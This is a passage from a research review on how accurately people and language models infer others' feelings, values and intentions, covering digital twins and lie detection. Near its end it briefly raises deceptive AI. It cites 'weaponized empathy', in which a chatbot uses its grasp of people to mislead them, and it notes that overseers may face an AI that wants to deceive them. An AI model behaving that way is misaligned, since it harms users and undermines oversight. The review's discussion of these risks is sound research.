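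People who had just heard the answers were hardly more confident than those who had not, with average ratings of 7.6 and 7.3 out of 10. Eyal and colleagues write that imagining the partner's day increased confidence, but neither of their two measures of confidence rose significantly, and one fell slightly.

If people don't notice how much asking helps, they may not bother to ask. *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021) reports three experiments on this. In the first, 46 students predicted how happy a chat partner would be with various ways of splitting money between them. They could ask the partner anything at any time, but only 12 asked about the partner's feelings, and those 12 were no more accurate than the rest. Most people probably feel much the same about getting more or less money, so the students may have been able to predict well enough from their own reactions.

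Asking a partner questions improved predictions of what the partner thought products cost and of the partner's attitudes on many topics. Most people in these experiments asked something, but only 23% asked thoroughly about prices and 12.5% about attitudes. Confidence kept people from asking, and telling them that asking was the best strategy didn't make them do it more. Participants seem to have chosen whether to ask, so part of the improvement may come from differences between people who ask and people who don't.

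Epley and Eyal (2019), in *Through a looking glass, darkly*, argue that asking people directly is the most widely effective way to become more accurate, and that people undervalue it. But asking is only as accurate as the target's answers, and most of these experiments couldn't test those answers because they used the target's own report to measure accuracy.

### Seeing the situation or hearing from someone who has been in it

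A judge can also learn about the target's situation. In *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, Zhou, Majka and Epley (2017) had people rate how 50 pictures made them feel while a camera recorded their faces. Judges then estimated these ratings. Some saw only the person's face, some only the picture, and some both.

Judges inferring someone's reaction to a picture were much more accurate when they saw the picture than when they saw the person's face, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Understanding Other People Requires 'Being' Them, Not Reading Them* (2017). Seeing both was no better than seeing the picture alone. Yet people expected the face to help. They overestimated how much an expression reveals and underestimated how similarly people react to the same thing.

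A gruesome picture upsets nearly everyone, so a judge who sees it can predict the target's reaction without knowing anything about the target. Seeing the target's face might have revealed how their reaction differed from most people's, but it didn't improve the estimates. The experiments are good evidence that knowing the situation helps, but they don't show that it improves distinctive accuracy. Even the help with ordinary reactions is limited, since, as Eyal and colleagues point out, a sighted person who walks around a room blindfolded learns little about what it is like to have been blind from birth.

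Reports from other people can provide similar information. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) asked 25 female students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Each woman saw either the man's profile and photograph or another woman's report of how much she had enjoyed her date with him. The report halved the error compared with the profile (National Geographic, *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*), but 75% of the women thought the profile would have been the better guide. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel if someone classed them as an unflattering personality type. Knowing one other student's reaction reduced the error by 63% compared with reading descriptions of the types.

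These students were predicting their own feelings, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about judging others. They suggest that one stranger's reaction can be more informative than a detailed description of an event. That reaction, like the blue chip in Dawes's example, is a sample of one, and it is useful when people react alike. Values may vary more than reactions to an insult. A widow's account of her husband's last weeks on a ventilator could help another woman imagine what ventilation is like, but not predict whether her own husband would think a few more weeks were worth it.

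### Practice with feedback

Judges can improve if they find out when they are wrong. Marangoni and colleagues showed judges films of three therapy clients. The judges generally became more accurate as they saw more of a client, and they improved faster if they learned what the client had actually been thinking and feeling. Some judges were consistently better than others across clients, with a reliability of .86. This is compatible with the small differences between judges in the study of new mothers, because a slight advantage on each thought adds up over 90 thoughts while luck averages out.

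Feedback can also replace projection, the use of one's own tastes to predict someone else's. In *Predicting Preferences*, West (1996) studied people learning to buy things for someone else. Those who found out which of their predictions were right did not show the false consensus effect. Without feedback, judges can be more accurate when their tastes are similar to the target's, but this advantage disappeared once they received feedback, because they then had evidence of the target's tastes.

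Practice with feedback doesn't always improve accuracy much. In *Gaze-Informed Modeling of Preference Learning and Prediction*, Smith and Krajbich (2019) asked 35 students to guess how much one man would pay to see each of 100 films, from $1 to $10. The students saw the correct answer after every guess and earned more for close ones. Their errors shrank, but the correlation between the number of films they had judged and their average error was only −.24. In a second set of 100 films, without new feedback, they were still off by about $2. If the man's answers had been spread evenly over the scale, someone who always guessed $5 would have been off by $2.50 on average.

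Smith and Krajbich compared the students' guesses with six models of how people might make them. The guesses of 20 students most closely followed each film's average rating on a popular film website. Another 11 seem to have predicted from what the man would pay for similar films. The remaining four averaged his most recent answers. So even though the students kept receiving correct information about the man, most students' guesses looked more like a base rate than a prediction specific to him. Following the website's ratings was sensible, since the man's answers correlated .43 with them.

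A student who learns that one man likes comedies has not become a better judge of other people. *Increasing empathic accuracy through practice and feedback in a clinical interviewing course* (Barone and Hutchings, 2005) comes closer to testing a general skill. Psychology graduate students inferred what therapy clients were thinking and feeling, and some of them practiced this with feedback for a semester. Both groups improved at inferring feelings, partly because the final test was easier, but those who had practiced with feedback did better at the end. This is encouraging, but it is only one course, and getting better at inferring clients' feelings during therapy might not extend to other settings or to inferring lasting priorities.

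### Payment and careful thought

Payment gives judges a reason to try harder but, unlike feedback, no new information. Klein and Hodges, in *Gender Differences and Motivation in Empathic Accuracy*, found that paying students for accuracy helped both men and women infer a person's thoughts and feelings more accurately, and removed the difference between men's and women's scores.

Payment has been less effective in most other tests. *Motivation and interpersonal sensitivity* (Hall, Blanch and colleagues, 2009) describes six earlier studies in which people judged nonverbal cues such as facial expressions. Payment made no significant difference in five and reduced accuracy in the other. Hall and colleagues then ran 11 experiments with 1,369 students. They offered some students money, told others that the test measured something important about them, and urged others to try hard. None of this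 made students better at interpreting or remembering nonverbal cues, but motivated students remembered more of what people had said.

In Ickes's procedure, judges depend heavily on the target's words, and a judge who is trying hard may miss fewer of them, which would explain Klein and Hodges's result. Effort would then help only when the target is saying something informative. It can't supply knowledge the judge has no access to, which may be why the couples in Bangladesh predicted each other's lottery choices so poorly even when Saha paid them for accuracy.

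Ma-Kellams and Lerner's *Trust Your Gut or Think Carefully?* (2016) links careful thinking, rather than intuition, to greater accuracy in inferring others' feelings. In two studies of senior professionals, those who relied more on intuition were less accurate. In another experiment, the researchers put professionals in either a systematic or an intuitive frame of mind, and the systematic group was more accurate. Yet when they asked 100 people how to coach an employee to infer others' feelings, 74 recommended intuition over analysis.

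Eyal and colleagues' results suggest that following intuition may have reduced accuracy more than analysis improved it. Telling people to follow their intuition lowered the number of faces they judged correctly from 18.9 to 17.8 out of 24, while telling them to think especially hard had no significant effect. Ma-Kellams and Lerner's comparison of systematic with intuitive thinking can't show whether either group differed from people thinking as they normally would. One of their tests shows only the area around a person's eyes and counts the most common answer among earlier raters as correct, so it measures agreement with those raters rather than knowledge of what the person felt.

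### Therapists, managers and politicians

Professionals who spend years judging other people may have learned things that no short experiment could teach, but that probably depends on how often they find out they were wrong.

Therapists hear a lot about their clients' feelings but rarely learn exactly what a client was thinking at a given moment. A client may also agree with a mistaken interpretation out of politeness. In Barone and Hutchings's study, students who practiced with correct answers outperformed classmates who did not, which suggests that training in interviewing doesn't fully replace feedback. The study doesn't show whether experienced therapists are more accurate than laypeople.

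Marketing managers get sales figures, which arrive late and also reflect prices, advertising and competitors. In 2015 Hattula and colleagues reported four studies in which 480 experienced managers predicted what consumers would want. Managers who deliberately took the consumer's perspective relied more on their own tastes and paid less attention to market research. Hattula and colleagues suggest that because managers are consumers too, thinking like a consumer brings their own preferences to mind. Managers relied less on their own preferences when the researchers explicitly told them to set those preferences aside.

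This seems to contradict Eyal and colleagues, who found that perspective taking tends to reduce projection. But their participants usually had a particular person to think about, while the managers had to imagine consumers in general. Projection is risky in the second case, as it was when Hoch's business students predicted consumers' attitudes.

Broockman and Skovron (2018) surveyed 3,765 American state politicians about nine issues and found that politicians of both parties greatly overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies. Republicans made the largest errors. Politicians misjudged their constituents despite having strong reasons to know what voters want and hearing from many people about it. One possible cause is that Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators, so politicians may have been learning from an unrepresentative sample.

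In 2023 Walgrave and colleagues found that elected representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland estimated public opinion hardly more accurately than ordinary citizens did. They often misjudged their own party's voters too. Pilet and colleagues reported in 2024 that most politicians in those four countries overestimated how conservative the public was. Elections don't correct such errors well, because they come every few years and a defeated candidate can't tell which positions voters disliked. Opinion polls would be better feedback on the issues they cover.

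These politicians were estimating what share of a population held a view, so they might misjudge their district and still infer an individual's views very well. Physicians do judge individuals, but they predict patients' wishes no better than relatives do. *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* cites research in which physicians interrupted patients after 23 seconds on average.

### How much short experiments can tell

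Eyal and colleagues' experiments are good evidence against the advice to imagine another person's perspective, but they are weak evidence about long training. Participants received only a few sentences of instruction, and the skill might take years to build.

Longer training does seem to increase empathy. Most of the 63 studies reviewed in *Can Empathy be Trained?* found an increase after training. But someone can become more empathic, by feeling more concern for others, without guessing their thoughts more accurately. The politicians, and the long-married couples who misjudged each other's tastes, show that years of experience alone don't guarantee accuracy either. A better test would have experienced professionals, newly trained professionals and laypeople judge the same strangers, with some people in each group receiving feedback.

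The evidence so far favors methods that give the judge new information. Asking the target provides their own answer, and feedback shows how the target differed from the judge's expectations. Seeing the target's situation, or hearing from someone else who has been in it, also adds information, but mainly about how people in general react. Imagining the target's perspective or trying harder adds no new information, though either can still help when the target has already said something useful that an inattentive judge would miss.

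To learn someone's values, a judge would therefore do better to ask about specific choices than to think harder about what the person is like. She would also need to check the answers against what the person later does, because someone with a reason to mislead her can give answers that leave her more wrong than before.

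## People and machines on the same inference task

Human judges do better when they get new information about a target. A language model starts with a great deal of information about people in general from its training text, and a researcher can add a transcript, a diary or survey answers about one person. The model can then do the same task as a human judge, often as well or better. How to interpret that success depends on whether it comes from the general information or from the information about the target.

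Computers had beaten some human judges well before current models existed. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell used a computer program to predict people's personalities from their Facebook Likes. Its predictions correlated .56 on average with people's self-ratings, compared with .49 for ratings by friends. The program had learned from many thousands of other users which Likes go with which self-ratings, an advantage that friends lack.

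### Feelings and personality traits

Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the lines*, gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of films in which people told emotional stories from their own lives. They compared the models' inferences about the storytellers' feelings with those of 127 students, who either read the same transcripts or watched the films. The models were at least as accurate as the students on both positive and negative emotions, even though the students who watched the films could also see the storytellers' faces and hear their voices.

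That is impressive, since Hall and Schmid Mast's judges scored about nine points lower with a transcript than with a soundtrack. But the students did not know the storytellers, and a judge can learn a lot about the situation from an emotional story. A high score could therefore come mostly from knowing how people usually react, as it did when judges could see the pictures a target was looking at.

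Tests of emotional intelligence depend even more on general knowledge. They have answer keys, and the judge doesn't have to infer what any particular person feels. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% on five such tests, while people had averaged 56% in the original validation studies.

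*AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) directly tested knowledge of people in general. Humans and AI models estimated how strongly the answers to two personality questions go together, such as whether people who say they worry a lot also say they are shy. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a specialized network called PersonalityMap were more accurate than most laypeople and most academic experts. But when the researchers took the median prediction of each group, the experts beat GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus on most measures.

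Models can also infer how a person differs from others. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven models score people's personality traits from daily video diaries or recordings of them talking about whatever was on their minds. The scores agreed with self-ratings about as closely as friends' and relatives' ratings do in published research, or more closely. The models' scores also predicted daily behavior and mental health outcomes.

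The University of Michigan press release about this research, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do, but acknowledges that the researchers did not test the models against either group. The published figures for family and friends are based on judgments of other people, who may have been easier or harder to judge.

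A model that works from someone's own words may also repeat his mistakes about himself, which raises its agreement with his questionnaire.

Other results are much weaker. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), the best model's predictions correlated at most .27 with people's answers to any of ten personality questions. For the question about being outgoing and sociable, every model's correlation was negative. Answers to single questions are less reliable than scores for whole traits, which may explain part of the difference from Wright and colleagues' results. People also reveal less about themselves in some conversations than in a diary.

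### Values that readers see in posts

A machine might also infer values from what people write online. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans each read 30 posts from the social network X and rated how strongly each post expressed the 19 values in Schwartz's revised model. They often disagreed. For example, readers of a post saying that not all disabilities are visible agreed that it expressed concern for everyone's welfare and did not express tradition, but disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

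The table shows how closely various ratings of a post agreed with those of a single reader.

| Source of the ratings | Average correlation with a reader's ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | .165 |
| One other reader | .201 |
| Average of the post's other readers | .260 |
| GPT-4o trained on 600 posts whose readers mostly agreed | .294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to each reader | .334 |

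All these correlations are low partly because of how the researchers calculated them. Most readers gave most values a zero. Two readers who each noticed one faint value, but not the same one, have a slightly negative correlation, and two who noticed none drop out of the calculation even though they agree perfectly. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing sources than for judging how good any of them is.

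Beating a random reader is easier than it sounds. Suppose each reader's ratings combine a perception that all readers share with a part unique to that reader. If two readers' ratings correlate .201, then by Spearman's formula each reader's ratings correlate √.201, or about .45, with the shared perception. A machine that had learned only the shared perception could reach .45, well above the trained model's .294.

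None of these figures measures accuracy about the people who wrote the posts, because nobody asked them what they valued. Someone might post about invisible disabilities because she has one, or because her employer is running a campaign. The trained model learned how readers interpret posts, including any mistakes that readers share.

For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly a reader held the value also helped predict whether he would see it in a post, which looks like projection. The most successful model used each reader's answers to 25 extra questions to predict how that reader would rate a post. If a reader's own values lead him to misread writers, a model that reproduces his bias will agree with him more but infer the writers' values less accurately.

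### Choosing between two lives

For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues asked a broadly representative sample of 2,907 Americans to read pairs of life stories and choose which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories differed in income, age at death, hardship at work and much else. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 choose between the same lives. They ran the model before publishing the survey results, so it could not have learned them in training.

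Two Americans who read the same pair agreed 61% of the time, a correlation of .22. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 67% of the time, a correlation of .33, or about 68% if it reasoned first, a correlation of .36. GPT-5.4's choice therefore predicts a random American's choice better than another American's choice does.

But neither study measures how well people infer other people's preferences or perceptions. The other American chose for herself, so using her choice to predict someone else's treats her as assuming that everyone would choose as she did. She might have done much better if she had tried to predict what most people would choose. The readers of social media posts likewise reported what they saw themselves and weren't asked to predict what other readers would see.

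GPT-5.4 also had no information about the person it was supposed to match, so all of its success comes from predicting what most people prefer. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it picked the majority's choice in 86% to 92% of pairs. A judge who always knew the majority's choice would have a correlation of at most √.22, or .47, and agree with individuals at most about 73% of the time. The researchers accept that their test can't show whether a model can predict the preferences of specific individuals.

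### Values inferred from a month of conversation

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) came closer to testing knowledge of an individual's values. Twenty people in their twenties texted for about a month with a chatbot that was instructed to chat like a curious friend. The instructions did not mention values. A model then predicted each person's answers to Schwartz's 57-question survey from their messages, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real answers.

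The two sets of value scores correlated at about .58. On the survey's six-point scale, 30.1% of the predictions were exactly right and 63.6% were within one point. The researchers did not compare these figures with a baseline. A judge who answered 4 every time would be within one point of half the answers even if people used all six points equally often, and answers about values are rarely spread so evenly. Some of the .58 correlation could come from knowing that most people put kindness above power. The study also has no human benchmark, because no friend or stranger read the messages and made the same predictions.

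The participants also compared two charts of their values without knowing which came from the survey and which from the model. Fifteen preferred the survey's chart and five preferred the model's. Some of those five may have been right, since one realized she had misread some survey questions, and another thought that Koreans like her tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale.

The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and to underestimate how much they valued tradition. It also assumed that people didn't care about things they hadn't mentioned. One man had rated his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model predicted a 2 because he had never brought the subject up. After reading its explanation, he said it was true that he didn't think about such things. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have denied a value he really held because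 the explanation was fluent.

People can find a description convincing even if it contains no information about them. In another part of the study, models answered personal questions as if they were the participant, and participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 1 to 6. Answers based on the participants' conversations averaged 4.8, but answers based on random values averaged 3.7, apparently because some were pleasant and vague. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, but this is weak evidence that the model understood theirs.

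### How much digital twins know about individuals

A digital twin usually draws on much more information than a month of casual messages. Park and colleagues had an AI interview each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, on topics from their childhoods to their views on society. The interviews did not include the survey questions that the twins later answered.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives the twins' accuracy in an earlier version of the study as a ratio to how consistently participants repeated their own answers. The ratio was .74 for twins that had only demographic facts, .83 for those that had the interview and .86 for those that also had survey answers. In the current version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the ratios work out to .76, .87 and .92.

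Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 data set to take part in 19 new studies, and compared their answers with those of digital twins given their earlier answers to more than 500 questions. The 164 outcomes included whether people would share an article or apply for a job. The table shows both tests, but the percentages are comparable only within a column because Park and colleagues counted exact matches, while Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses.

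| Basis of the prediction | General Social Survey, exact matches | 19 new studies, accuracy | 19 new studies, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 35% | 62.9% | .001 |
| The model with no personal data | – | 73.4% | .080 |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | – | – |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 74.6% | .145 |
| Earlier survey answers | 69.3% | 74.8% | .197 |
| Interview | 69.4% | – | – |
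| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | – | – |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | – | – |

On the General Social Survey, predictions from demographic facts were only about one percentage point more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Predictions from the interview and survey answers together were 13.5 points more accurate than that guess, which is two thirds of the way to the participants' own consistency. These twins clearly have distinctive accuracy. Some of it was easy to achieve, because the interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten. For about another four in ten, the interviews contained relevant information the model could reason from. For example, a participant who says he is a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

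In the 19 new studies, more than 500 earlier answers made the twins only 1.4 points more accurate than the same model with no personal data, and not significantly more accurate than the model with only demographic facts. The correlations improved more. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen, using the example of two people of similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographic facts might predict 3 for both. Their full twins might predict 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still off by one point for each.

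Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared twins and similar models with an even simpler rule, which predicts that everyone will give the average human answer to each question. The rule beat the models by 1.1 to 2.9 points in all four data sets, including Twin-2K-500 and the 19 new studies. The original Twin-2K-500 twins' accuracy of 71.7% therefore doesn't show that they captured anything about individuals. The rule does have one unfair advantage, since it uses an average that has to be found by surveying people.

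Ahn and colleagues then looked only at how individuals differed from the averages. The twins' predictions accounted for 5.3% of this variation in Twin-2K-500 and 4.4% in the new studies. Judging by people's repeated answers, 61.2% of the variation in Twin-2K-500 is stable, so the twins predicted about 9% of what a perfect judge could. Most of the stable variation was specific to particular questions. For example, a person may like jazz more and cilantro less than most people do, and her tendency to give high ratings wouldn't predict either.

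The earlier answers contained more information than the twins used. A simple statistical model given the same records accounted for 15.4% of the variation in Twin-2K-500 and 9.0% in the new studies. But unlike the twins, the model had also been trained on other participants' answers to the questions it was predicting.

Park and colleagues' twins probably did better mainly because the questions were closer to the information the model had. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, and a life story reveals a lot about those. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within Twin-2K-500. On ten questions about which policies people support, the predictable reactions that the twins captured made up 13.4% of the variation between individuals, compared with 0.4% on 29 other questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins from a German household survey about work, family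 and spending, and their best twins had a correlation of .59 across people. These results are mildly encouraging for inferring values, which are closer to politics and religion than to most of what the 19 studies asked about.

A better model may also have helped Park and colleagues, but newer models don't always predict individuals better. In the new studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro accounted for less of the variation between people than the older GPT-4.1 did. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* likewise reports that twins can reproduce average effects in behavioral experiments but reveal little about who differs from the average, and that newer models don't reliably fix this.

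Park and colleagues' results for personality look better than they are. The twins given interviews and survey answers had a correlation of .86 with people's Big Five self-ratings, far above the .40 to .50 for spouses in Connelly and Ones's meta-analysis. But according to Peng and colleagues, Park's team correlates each participant's answers with the twin's across questions, so a twin can score well by reproducing common patterns, such as most people rating themselves as more agreeable than anxious. Twins given only demographic facts had a correlation of .73, although their average error was the same as if they had predicted the average for everyone. The correlations for spouses are calculated across people on a single trait, which is a much harder test.

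### How models' errors differ from projection

A human judge who lacks information often falls back on her own answer, while a twin seems to default to the answer the model would give for anyone. In the 19 new studies, the full twins' answers were closer to the answers the model gave with no personal data (0.18 apart on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the answers of the people they represented (0.25). Better information can reverse this. Park and colleagues' best twins matched the model's generic answer 64% of the time and the real person's answer 73%.

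Peng and colleagues also criticize their twins for being too alike, since the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. But for predicting individuals, the answers varied too much. Cronbach showed that a judge with little insight should keep her predictions close to the average. Ahn and colleagues report that the twins' typical spread in these studies was 63% of the human spread. At a correlation of about .2, the spread that minimizes squared error is only 20% of the human spread. By the formula used earlier for projection, predictions with a 63% spread have a squared error about 14% larger than predicting the average for everyone, even if every average is correct. Training a model on people's earlier answers raised the spread to 93% of the human level but made the model worse at predicting individuals' reactions to particular questions. Researchers who want a realistic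 simulated population need that wider spread, but it makes the model appear to have more information about individuals than it does.

The twins were also more likely than the people they represented to say that people are fair and can be trusted, more willing to pay taxes to improve health care, and more accepting of hiring algorithms. Residents of Greater Manchester made the opposite mistake by underestimating how much their neighbors cared about other people's welfare. A model could correct this cynicism, but it could also present a population as kinder than it is. The twins' answers correlated less with those of the people they represented when one answer was clearly more socially acceptable, which suggests that the twins give that answer even for people who don't.

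Models also predict that people will be more rational than they are. Twins answered factual questions perfectly when the people they represented did not. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a well-known experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because they were reproducing published findings rather than predicting behavior. In Park and colleagues' economic games, which people played for real money, the twins chose more like someone trying to earn as much as possible than the people did. Giving the twins people's interviews and survey answers did not reduce this bias. The twins' average error was between 0.27 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28).

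In 2024 Ryan Liu and colleagues found that several leading models predicted that people would choose between gambles more rationally than they do. But when the models had to infer people's preferences from their choices, their inferences closely matched human ones, because people also expect others to choose rationally. Agreement between people and models can therefore hide a mistake that both make. For example, both might infer that a woman prefers her employer's standard pension plan when she kept it only because she never looked at the alternatives.

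Different people project different answers, so some of their errors cancel out when researchers average their estimates, as they did in the grocery survey. Averaging a thousand copies of one model would leave its usual bias in place. Combining different models may help, and Wright and colleagues got their best agreement with self-ratings that way. But models trained on similar text may share many errors.

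A model's errors may also affect some groups more than others. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Park and colleagues' twins, which used richer information, had smaller accuracy gaps by education and income than twins based on demographic facts. These gaps were no larger than the differences in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers.

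### From matching people to knowing what they value

One argument that models know what people value is that people know one another's values and models now match people at inferring them. The conclusion is most plausible for people in general. GPT-5.4 picked the life that most people preferred in about nine pairs out of ten, which takes some knowledge of how people weigh money against a longer life. If such a model recommends something that almost everyone would hate, the reason is probably not ignorance of common preferences.

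The argument is much weaker for the values of a particular person. Models have matched people mainly at inferring feelings and personality traits, and someone can be good at either without knowing what another person would make sacrifices for. Yun and colleagues compared a model's inferences with people's own values, but they had no human judges for comparison.

The choice of human judge also matters. Most of the judges that the models matched were strangers or people answering for themselves. A stranger is a reasonable benchmark for a chatbot with a new user, but software that makes decisions on someone's behalf should infer that person's values at least as accurately as a close friend would. Youyou and colleagues compared a machine with friends on personality traits, and the Swiss resuscitation study compared one with partners, but such direct comparisons seem rare. Even a model as accurate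 as the close informants in the Estonian study would put about a third of people on the wrong side of the median for a given value.

The criterion is another weakness. If researchers score judges against a person's own questionnaire answers, and those answers are flattering, a friend who knows better will score lower than a model that reproduces them.

Knowing what someone values also doesn't mean wanting him to have it. A swindler may understand better than his victim's children how much the victim longs to be useful, and the fraud works because he understands this. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of people to mislead them. A model built to do this could pass every test of accuracy described here.

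## People judging the intentions of liars and of AI systems

Most of the targets described so far were cooperating. The newlyweds marked the dishes they wanted, and the new mothers had no reason to hide that they were tired. A swindler, however, tries to make his victim misjudge his intentions. When a target wants to mislead, researchers can't use his own report to check how accurately others judged him. An overseer deciding whether to trust an AI system may also be dealing with a target that wants to mislead.

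### Telling lies from truths

Researchers who study lying can check judges' accuracy because they assign some people to lie and others to tell the truth. They then show the statements to judges who don't know which is which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges and 4,435 speakers. The judges had no training or equipment and had never met the speakers.

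People judging whether statements were true or lies were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of the true statements but 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Average accuracy varied little between studies, with a standard deviation of six percentage points, some of which was due to chance.

In most of these experiments, half of the statements were lies, which is probably a far higher share than people encounter in a normal day. The table applies the 61% and 47% rates to other proportions of lies.

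| Share of statements that are lies | Judge's hit rate | Hit rate of someone who believes everything | Share of the judge's accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 50% | 55% |
| 10% | 60% | 90% | 12% |
| 1% | 61% | 99% | 1% |

If one statement in ten is a lie, someone who believes every statement will be right far more often than the judge, and 88% of the judge's accusations will be against honest people. People would presumably make fewer accusations where they expected fewer lies. Still, based on the table, the tendency to believe seems sensible in everyday life, as long as a missed lie doesn't do much harm.

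Judges did worst when they saw a speaker on silent video. They did about as well with only a transcript as with both sound and picture. Bond and DePaulo attribute the poor results with silent video to a stereotype of the liar as a tormented person who fidgets and looks away. Video shows who looks tormented, but honest people can look that way too. Speakers with a strong motive to be believed also seemed more deceptive, which puts innocent suspects at a disadvantage because their motive is as strong as anyone's.

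Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, concluded from four meta-analyses that people detect lies poorly mainly because liars give few useful signs. People in every culture believe that liars avoid eye contact (Levine, 2018), but correcting such beliefs would not help much, because liars and honest people behave too much alike.

Police officers, judges and psychiatrists have had more practice at detecting lies than most people. According to *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*, Bond and DePaulo found that such professionals were 54.51% accurate and novices 53.31%. A few studies had found that some groups, such as secret service agents, did better, but critics have attributed those results to chance. Practice helps people who find out when they were wrong, and a detective who believes a good liar may never find out. The comparison is still a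 little unfair to professionals, because at work they can check a story and question the suspect again.

The communication researcher Timothy Levine recommends checking people's claims. His truth-default theory holds that people are honest most of the time and believe one another unless something makes them suspicious. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) name evidence and confessions as the two best ways to detect a lie, but participants in the usual experiment can't use either. A manager who suspects that an employee invented a hotel bill, for example, will learn little from his face, but she can call the hotel. In 2002, Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked students how they had found out about a lie. Most mentioned other people, physical evidence or a confession, and hardly any had relied only on how the liar behaved at the time.

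The 54% figure is the accuracy of people who have only a stranger's words and manner to go on, so it doesn't apply to people who have time and can investigate.

### Advice from a lie-detecting model

Someone judging an account with no other evidence might do better with a machine's advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read ten short accounts of past events, such as an operation or a car accident. Each account came with a verdict from what participants believed was a lie-detecting AI. A slider showed the verdict, true or false, and how confident the AI was, and participants gave their own verdict on a matching slider.

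The researchers simulated the AI, setting its verdicts to be right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other, and they told each group how accurate its AI was.

They scored each judge by the area under the curve, or AUC. AUC is the probability that the judge rated a randomly chosen true account as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a judge rates two true accounts 80 and 40 and two false ones 60 and 20. The true account has the higher rating in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUC is .75. Guessing gives .50 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A general tendency to believe people doesn't lower the score, because adding ten points to every rating leaves the order unchanged.

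| Stated accuracy of the AI | AUC of the AI alone | AUC of people who saw its verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | .90 | .76 |
| 54% | .54 | .57 |

People advised by the accurate AI would have scored .90 if they had copied its slider every time. Because they also used their own judgment, they scored .76.

Good advice still seems to have helped people a great deal, though much less than it could have. Loconte and colleagues had no group that judged the accounts unaided, but Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis allows a rough comparison. If judges' impressions of truths and lies follow bell curves, the average ability in that meta-analysis corresponds to an AUC of about .57, which is also what people scored with the nearly useless AI.

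Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring, which pooled everyone's ratings even though people use sliders differently. One participant's 60 may mean the same as another's 75, and such differences lower a pooled AUC even if neither participant ever overturned a correct verdict.

People moved the rating toward "true" by an average of 19 points out of 100 when the AI called an account false, but toward "false" by only 5 when it called an account true. Evidently, people still tend to believe an account after an explicit accusation. Loconte and colleagues also report that people departed further from the AI's verdict the more confident it was, which they interpret as a dislike of confident accusations. The same pattern could also appear if people ignored the AI. Someone who rated every account 60 would be 15 points away from a hesitant accusation of 45 and 55 points away from a confident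 one of 5.

Participants also overrated themselves. On a scale from 1 (the algorithm is better) to 10 (I am better), those told that the AI was right 89% of the time averaged 5.95, slightly in their own favor.

An earlier experiment, by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere in 2021, used an actual classifier that was right 69% of the time. When people could overrule or adjust its output, accuracy fell to about chance. Loconte and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, which suggests that people and AI together tend to do better than either alone on tasks where people are the better judges, but worse than the AI alone where the AI is better.

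An overseer can rely on a machine's advice only if she knows how accurate it is on the cases in front of her, which is hard to know for lies. Loconte and colleagues describe classifiers that are 60% to 90% accurate but do much worse on new kinds of statement. Markowitz and Levine had four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge 700 statements from five datasets. The models were right 54.6% of the time, about as often as people. Giving the models the main writings on one of seven theories of deception left their accuracy at 54.5%, but the share of statements they judged true varied greatly with the theory. It was 32% with one theory and 88% with Levine's. Newer models may do better, but a confident verdict from one is poor evidence until someone has tested it on the kind of lie in question.

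### Spotting the deceptive machine

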